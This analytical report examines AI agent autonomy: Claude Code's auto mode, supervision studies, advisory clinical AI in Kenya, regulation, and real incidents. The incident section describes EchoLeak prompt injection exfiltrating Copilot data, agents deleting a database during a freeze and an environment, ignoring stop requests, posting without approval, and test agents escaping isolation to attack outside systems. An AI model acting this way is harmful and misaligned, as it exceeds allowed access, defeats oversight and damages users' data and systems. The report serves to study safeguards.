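| 22 October | Anthropic announces that new sessions in most Claude apps on those three plans will start in auto mode from the following week, with Enterprise customers to follow |

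Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

The company gave safety as one reason for the change, citing the tester study and other tests. It also wanted agents to work longer without interruption, and argued that this makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical for tasks that take hours. It reported that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. But the users who switched may already have been the most productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how good or useful the changes were.

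In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. A large increase is to be expected, because the main change in auto mode is that it removes most interruptions.

Whether the new default is looser depends on what the user did before. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so it adds a check for a user who had approved every Python program. A user who read each prompt carefully loses that review, and Anthropic conceded in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for such a person. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without the classifier's review, on the grounds that developers can inspect them later through version control. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty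 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

When auto mode launched, Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. By July, its staff had told Willison that "almost every single person" at Anthropic used it.

### How supervision changes with experience

Developers were already giving Claude Code more freedom before auto mode existed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

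Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is plausible for software, but the most common reason for an interruption was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), which is weak evidence of whether users catch dangerous actions. Interrupting also works only when someone can still repair the damage. A developer can restore an edited file, but a clerk who interrupts the assistant just after it has paid a fraudster is too late to stop the payment.

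The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred fewer prompts from the start.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed more, with the cutoff for the top 0.1% rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

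The study also looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), possibly because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

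Claude made these judgements from the text around each call, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified a person where there was none. The figures are therefore upper bounds on the human involvement Claude could see. A company may have someone review the results later, which Anthropic would not see.

### Firms that keep their agents short

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that many companies deliberately limit their agents tightly. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments between April and November 2025. Among the 60 deployed systems for which respondents reported how long the agent ran before a person intervened, 68% ran for at most ten steps and 47% for fewer than five.

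In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in a live computer system and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change the system.

These designs resemble plan-action separation and advisory systems, but the teams chose them mainly to make agents reliable, and told the researchers that quality and correctness came before security. A sequence chosen for reliability can still let untrusted text influence how the agent carries out each task, so it may not protect against that text the way a design like CaMeL is meant to. A limit on the number of steps doesn't prevent a harmful payment either, because a payment takes only one step.

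Most of these firms also had little need for speed. Of the 53 deployed systems for which the question was answered, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interview cases could work in the background. This matters for Gwern's argument that a human approver holds the whole system back, because the delay does almost no harm if a report can wait until morning, although the review still takes up a person's time.

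Pan and colleagues recruited participants mostly through their own professional networks and events for agent developers, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry. Their data also predate auto mode.

Products for a wider market often leave more to the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information up to the end of 2025. Three coding or command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two others, including Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started.

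People often supervise business agents closely while designing them, but much less afterwards. On six of the 13 business platforms in the index, a trigger such as a new email can start an agent that runs without any human involvement. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it. A company could easily build its invoice-paying assistant this way, with every incoming invoice starting a run.

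Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Some agents may therefore have limits that their developers never described. The index also can't show how common advisory systems are, because it includes only agents that can change something on a computer.

### Counting the tools that act

Data on the tools available to agents give a closer measure of the shift from reading to acting. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that help with reasoning, and action tools, which directly change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Over those 16 months, action tools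 rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but users downloaded them far more than other kinds. The number of MCP packages with payment functions grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match download figures to only about a fifth of the packages, and a download doesn't show whether an agent ever called the tool. The count also treats each installation as one use of every tool in the package, so someone who installs a browser package only to read web pages adds to the count for action tools. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other IT work.

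Downloads of tools that only read or reason grew along with downloads of action tools. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If tools that only read or reason made up roughly 35% of the later figure, they accounted for about five million downloads, some 60 times the January 2025 total for all tools.

A tool's ability to act doesn't determine how closely people supervise it. Stein's figures would be the same whether an agent with an email tool sent messages freely or asked before each one.

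### The prediction about competition

Gwern predicted that competition would push people from advisory tools to agents, because agents get more done. The records support the predicted shift better than the explanation for it. ChatGPT and Perplexity both began in 2022 as products that answered questions, and Staufer and colleagues note that both later gained the ability to act. The rise in action downloads and the spread of automatic approval are also consistent with the shift. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

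It is harder to show that competition caused these changes. Some of the pressure clearly came from users who disliked the prompts. Before auto mode was available, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had started building his own version, which approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. He later left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and got three pull requests. OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic reviewer, so at least two leading rivals offer this kind of feature. None of this shows that a firm lost business because it kept a person in charge, which would be necessary to support the prediction.

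The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from the firms that Pan and colleagues studied, which had agents in real use and still kept their runs short and supervised. Even the enthusiastic customers in Vorwerck's account kept some limits. The Nuro engineer checks comments on other people's code before they go out, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of platform engineering set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these success stories, so customers who regretted the switch are unlikely to appear, but the company had no obvious reason to overstate how much manual review its customers kept.

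Whether these limits last depends largely on why firms keep them. If the main reason is that agents are unreliable, as many of the teams told Pan and colleagues, firms may drop the limits as models improve, and the prediction will have been early rather than wrong. If the reason is that a mistake would be expensive or impossible to reverse, better models will weaken it much more slowly. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. Repeating their survey when teams are using newer models would be a good test.

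For now, the records fit the narrower prediction that people stop approving individual steps when these are frequent and easy to undo, as they often are in programming. People seem slower to give up control over payments, production systems and messages sent in their name. The invoice company has reason to expect its clerk to loosen the approval prompts for reading and sorting mail, so the limit on payments should be set in the bank's permissions, where the clerk's settings file can't change it.

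Anthropic's data can't show how many companies chose an advisory system and kept it, because its study of other companies' agents counted tool calls, which a system without tools doesn't make. The records also come overwhelmingly from programming and from one company's models. Privacy rules prevent even Anthropic's researchers from checking most of the underlying conversations by hand.

Usage records also can't show what effect changing the default would have, because users choose their own settings and those who loosen them differ from those who don't. Anthropic could find out by randomly assigning some new users to start in manual mode, then comparing their output and their agents' serious mistakes with everyone else's. Outsiders can't run that experiment because only Anthropic controls the default and sees what happens under each default.

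## Advisory systems in clinics and operations, and how the law treats them

Some clinics use AI that only gives advice and rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes. Researchers there can track whether clinicians take the advice and what happens to patients when they do. Usage records of coding agents leave out this kind of information.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, checks the clinician's notes during each visit. When the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is a comment the clinician can open. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't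 have to change anything.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind.

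| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

However, the physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be an improvement in note-taking. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

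In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

### Warnings that changed nothing

An adviser that cannot act prevents an error only if someone listens. Let $e$ be the share of visits in which the clinician makes an error, $s$ the share of those errors that the tool flags, and $h$ the share of flagged errors that the clinician then corrects. The tool prevents errors in a share

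$$B = e\,s\,h$$

of visits. A better model can raise $s$, but if clinicians ignore every warning, $B$ is zero.

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved. At first this happened in 35–40% of visits in the AI group, about the same as in the other group, where the software logged its warnings without showing them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed each how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

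The benefit grew as well. Clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 12.7% fewer in the main period. Penda was also improving the tool's prompts during that first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the increase.

Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning and in 34% of those that ended green, so the warnings carried information that clinicians could have used. A clinician may still have left a warning unresolved for a good reason, or may never have seen it.

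One of Penda's safety reports describes an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. The infant died. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software did not display alerts reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements.

Michigan Public (2026) reports a case with a better outcome. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect, and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She credits the tool and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

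### The trial that measured treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fewer documented errors mean healthier patients, in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

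The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a harmful event. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate instead favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval included 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

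The trial also did not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for treatment failures to fall from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study. A 13% fall in treatment failures would have meant about three fewer per 1,000 patients, well within the trial's range of 13 fewer to one more.

Clinicians again left much of the advice unused, and this time the researchers added no incentives to follow it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of these responses unjustified. The unused advice may have weakened the tool's effect on patients, though recovery also depends on many things other than a clinic visit.

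The panel found no serious harm caused by the tool. However, the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

### Harmful advice that reached the record

Clinician review is also supposed to stop bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from an earlier deployment at Penda's clinics in 2024. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. The clinicians kept out the other 48, or about 42%. They did better than the testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands, but this rate is a weak basis for a safety guarantee.

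The tool also fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 visits. By a simple count, it helped more often than it harmed, but the count doesn't account for how serious each case was. A recommendation in the record doesn't prove that a patient came to harm.

Penda's own staff had found no unsafe advice when they audited 100 cases from the same early version and rated 99 of them. If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool changed between the reviews. Either way, a company that audits its own advisory tool may miss problems that outsiders would find.

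These results complicate Penda's efforts to make clinicians follow the warnings. If $b$ is the share of visits with harmful advice and $a$ the share of that advice that clinicians accept, the net share of visits improved is roughly

$$e\,s\,h - b\,a.$$

Coaching people to trust the tool should raise $h$, but it may raise $a$ too. Sound advice was far more common than harmful advice among the red alerts in the trial, so coaching may well be worthwhile, even though it weakens the independent judgement that was supposed to make the tool safe.

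### Cloud agents that investigate and recommend

Companies also sell advisory agents to the engineers who keep online services running. Two examples from late 2025 show why claims that an agent is "read-only" need checking.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent described an agent that reads logs, performance data and configuration to find the cause of a fault. In review mode, the agent proposes a repair, waits for a person to approve it, and then carries it out itself. In autonomous mode, it doesn't wait for approval. Human review is therefore a setting, much like the approval prompts in Claude Code.

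A separate choice determined what the agent's own account could do. With "Reader" permissions, the account could not change the resources it examined. This was a firmer limit than review mode, but the agent could ask a user to lend it their permissions for a particular action, and if the user agreed, the limit no longer applied to that action.

Amazon set a different limit on AWS DevOps Agent, which it released as a preview in December 2025. The agent could examine monitoring data, code and recent deployments, then write a plan for engineers to carry out. According to Amazon's documentation, the agent's tools could not alter a customer's resources, except to open tickets and support cases. An engineer's approval was not enough to let the agent make a repair. But the agent could still have an indirect effect if someone acted on a ticket it opened.

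Neither company's documentation from that time included independent data on outcomes, such as how often engineers rejected a bad repair. The Kenyan studies are therefore much better evidence about advisory systems, although engineers can often test a repair before applying it, while clinicians usually can't test a treatment first.

### US law asks whether a clinician can check the advice

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the tool's advisory role was never tested there as a legal question. In the United States, the answer depends on four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains them in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four:

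1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

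The last criterion requires software to make human review possible. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the version issued on 29 January. In it, the FDA recommends telling the clinician, among other things, how developers built and tested the software, what data they used, and what is missing or unknown about the particular patient.

The clinician also needs time to review the software's advice. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may avoid regulation, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA makes this distinction because it expects automation bias to grow when people have to act quickly. By this reasoning, AI Consult's alert about an infant with low oxygen would be hard to treat as unregulated advice, even if its comments on a routine prescription might qualify.

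Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved the existing time limit from the third criterion to the fourth and still did not define "time-critical".

The legal treatment also depends on who receives the advice. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some of it. A patient may have no way to judge the advice, as a professional is supposed to be able to do.

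This test's weakness is that it concerns what the maker intends and what the clinician can check, so a tool could meet all four criteria while busy clinicians accept everything it recommends. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were also free to check the advice, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

The FDA is considering a more graduated approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The approach would place each function on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. A strongly worded instruction would rank as riskier than a plain risk score, even though both are only text.

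*FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the agency also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice to a patient any less directive. The Kenyan results give some reason to doubt that it does, since a tool's influence depended much more on how managers presented it than on its formal status, which never changed.

Doctors have reason to dislike a system that relies on them as the safeguard. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

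### When a credit score is a decision

European data protection law depends more on what the recipient does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only in certain cases, such as when the person gives explicit consent.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

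The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain it, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would not have had to explain the score to the applicant.

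The ruling means that a supplier can't keep its output from counting as an automated decision just by calling it a recommendation. Suppose the invoice company sells to sole traders and uses its assistant to recommend which of them should be allowed to pay later. The assistant can't refuse anyone, but if the clerk turns down nearly everyone it flags without looking further, the flag may count as an automated decision. The same software could be merely advisory at another company where the clerk checks each customer's history and often disagrees with the flag.

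As with Claude Code's approval rate, a high agreement rate alone doesn't show how carefully the clerk checked. The company would have better evidence if it recorded what the clerk examined and why they overruled the assistant when they did.

### Influence and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea to decide which systems need strict regulation. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing job applicants or a person's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four limited jobs:

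- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants probably could not, even if a manager makes every hiring decision, because the ranking is likely to affect whom the manager considers. The exemption also excludes any listed system that profiles people, so a typical credit-scoring system cannot qualify, however the lender uses the score.

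For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

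These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 requires developers to provide more than an "approve" button, but it sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. AI Consult already lets clinicians disregard any warning, and its developers worked hard to avoid tiring them with alerts. Yet in the 2024 records, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes. To find out whether such oversight is effective, a regulator would have to measure it in use, as the researchers did at Penda.

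## Incidents, sorted by the assumption that failed

Since 2025, several companies have learned from an accident or an outside researcher that an AI system could cause something they had meant to prevent. Each had relied on a false assumption about the software, the model or the people around it. The companies dispute some details, so the source of each account matters.

### Filters would make the answer harmless

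Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats. Only people inside the company can use it, and its answers appear on the employee's screen. In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way for an outsider to steal data through those answers and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, instructions hidden in it could make the answer carry confidential data out of the company without the employee clicking anything.

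Microsoft had already given Copilot a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and restrictions on the sites from which the page could load images. The attack got past all of them, so the false assumption was that these defences covered every way displayed text can send a request. When they failed, an attacker could reach anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved. As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator could have prevented this by changing a setting.

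No one appears to have been harmed. Ravia and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* both report that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's statement, but Aim Security, which sold protection against such attacks and had no reason to downplay them, also knew of no victims. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

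In a post about its general approach to prompt injection, which does not name EchoLeak, Microsoft (2025) says it prefers deterministic defences to ones that only make an attack less likely to succeed. After another researcher reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route and looked for variants. This is sound practice, but a block guarantees protection only on the routes it covers, and EchoLeak used routes that Copilot's existing blocks did not cover.

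Microsoft also relies on user consent where it cannot block an effect outright. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. Requiring consent in this way would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left while the answer was loading, with no step for the user to approve.

### The agent would obey a freeze

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by giving instructions to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was using it to build an application. He had called a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In an 18 July post reproduced by The Stack, he said the agent deleted the entire database during the freeze.

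The freeze was only an instruction, and the assumption that failed was that a model able to delete data would obey it. SaaStr complained afterwards that Replit had no planning-only mode, so users could not discuss ideas with the agent without risking changes to live code.

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* mentions screenshots in which the agent admitted to a "catastrophic error in judgement". This confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible apology without any record of why it produced the earlier command. According to SaaStr, the agent also could not tell users how to recover their data, because it tended to invent technical limitations and had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one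 click.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and Replit began giving each application separate databases for development and live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read its data only through a read-only copy. Unlike the freeze, this limit does not depend on the model following instructions.

The new limit does not fully protect live data. If the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the application can delete the same table from the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection here depends on a person again. A user can easily lose data when renaming a column, because Replit drops the data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. The limit also covers only the live database that Replit manages. An application may use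 an outside database instead, and the agent can read the project's stored passwords.

Older applications took longer to fix. Under Replit's previous system, an application, any copy of it, and the published versions of both all used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, nearly a year after the deletion.

Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* mentions a smaller case of the same kind. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw control of her personal computer in early 2026. She said it nearly wiped her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. A reliable stop button has to halt the harness instead of sending the model another message.

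### The permissions were no wider than people thought

In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had caused an outage the previous December. According to a summary of the report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, engineers let Kiro make some changes, it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used went down for 13 hours.

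Amazon rejects this account and attributes the interruption to "user error". It says a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) would have caused the same problem with any tool or with a manual change. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon says no customer asked about it. The Decoder, a technology news site, also quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

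The two accounts differ less than they seem to for judging the limit, because both describe permissions that allowed something nobody had intended. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by The Decoder, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. Changes of this kind normally needed a second person's approval, but these did not. If that is right, AWS had a sensible review process, but the agent was able to bypass it.

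A person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon says, but that doesn't make Kiro's involvement a "coincidence". An engineer may hold excessive permissions for years and never use them, because he knows that deleting a live system is a bad way to fix it, while an agent that considers deletion reasonable may use them on its first day. Amazon's explanation covers why the deletion was possible, but if the Financial Times is right, Kiro chose to delete the environment.

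Amazon responded with staff training, mandatory peer review for access to live systems and other safeguards that its statement does not specify. Peer review is a normal response to human mistakes, so these measures are consistent with the claim of user error, although The Decoder sees a tension between them. The more practical concern is that a reviewer may miss a bad change, as experiments on reviewers suggest, whereas removing a role's permission to delete the environment would block that deletion every time.

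The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but the evidence for it is poor. Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in an internal system or elsewhere in the company, but nobody has published enough to show whether that happened.

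### Someone would check the advice

In March 2026, The Information reported a security alert at Meta that began when an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the colleague followed its advice. The advice was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale, but says nobody mishandled any user data.

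Meta's spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response", and that the employee knew it was a bot because the post carried a disclaimer. The company blamed the engineer who followed the advice without making other checks. This fairly describes the last step, since a person changed the access settings. But the agent also acted when it posted its answer to a forum before the engineer who had asked for it could read it, which put the answer in front of someone who had not asked the agent for help.

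Two assumptions therefore failed. The first was that the agent's answer would go to the engineer who requested it, but the agent had a tool that could publish it. The second was that whoever received the advice would check it. Adding a disclaimer leaves safety almost as dependent on that check, because a disclaimer identifies the source of the advice but not its errors.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the incident prompted a security review, but Meta has not announced a specific fix. Meta could let the agent save drafts but not post them. It could also require a second approval for any change that gives more employees access to user data, which would protect against bad advice from people as well.

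Bad advice can also get past several readers in turn. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. The department received the final report the following July. An academic then noticed that the report cited two books their supposed author had never written and an article that didn't seem to exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article. The department learned of the errors in August, when a journalist asked about them.

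Deloitte's explanation is in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance released. Near the end of the project, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own chatbot, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. All of them had taken training that stressed checking AI output against the sources. They reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

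The department had also tried to control the use of AI. Deloitte had proposed using a particular AI tool to analyse the system's computer code, with a list of risks and precautions, and the department had assessed the proposal and agreed. The known errors came from formatting footnotes, which the approval did not cover, perhaps because that task looked like low-risk clerical work.

The department wrote that the errors risked undermining the report's credibility and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. It also complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had written to the Department of Finance saying it had done so. There is no sign that the false citations changed a decision about any jobseeker. Deloitte stood by its findings, and a department spokesperson quoted in Accounting Times confirmed that the recommendations had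 not changed.

Deloitte repaired the report through a second round of human checking, overseen by its chief risk officer. It corrected the citations, rewrote the summary of the court case and added a note on its use of AI. The letter that lists these changes describes the note as covering the approved tool for analysing code, and does not mention the chatbots that had produced the errors. According to the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), it published the new version in October 2025 and replaced it with another corrected version in February 2026, so the second round of checking had left something to correct even though it followed public embarrassment.

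Haryanto's position paper, *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, argues instead that the errors spread unchecked because no software tested the recommendations before they reached decision-makers. The letters show that people did check, which makes the case more worrying. Still, a program that looked up every cited work in a library catalogue would probably have flagged the invented books. The academic also accused Deloitte of citing a real article to support a claim its author rejects, which such a program would not have detected.

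### The isolated agents had no way out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in an environment meant to guarantee that they could not reach the internet directly. The only service they were allowed to use was a server that supplied software packages. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report that the agents used this server to communicate with one another, then exploited unknown flaws in it and in outside systems to reach the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The guarantee depended on the assumption that the permitted server could only deliver packages. OpenAI found that its usual product safeguards, which were switched off for the test, can make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. Lee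 and Lee point out that making attacks rarer does not repair the boundary.

In a related failure, Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, and that a malicious package one model had made ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The testers were wrong about the environment they had set up. A week later, Meta also reported unexpected autonomous behaviour in a cybersecurity test (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). For architectural limits, the more important question is why an agent in a test could reach a real system at all, which news reports obscure by describing all three companies' agents as having "gone rogue".

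### Absent, misplaced, or sound on a false assumption

Some of these limits existed only in someone's instructions or expectations. Others were real but applied to the wrong step. A few were sensible restrictions that would have worked if their designers had been right about the facts.

| Case | What was wrong with the limit | A check that would not depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Absent: the freeze was an instruction | A database login that cannot change live data |
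| Meta's forum | Absent for the agent's posts, misplaced for the advice | A tool that saves drafts only; a second approval before access widens |
| AWS, on the Financial Times's account | Misplaced: peer review did not cover the path Kiro used | A role that cannot delete the environment |
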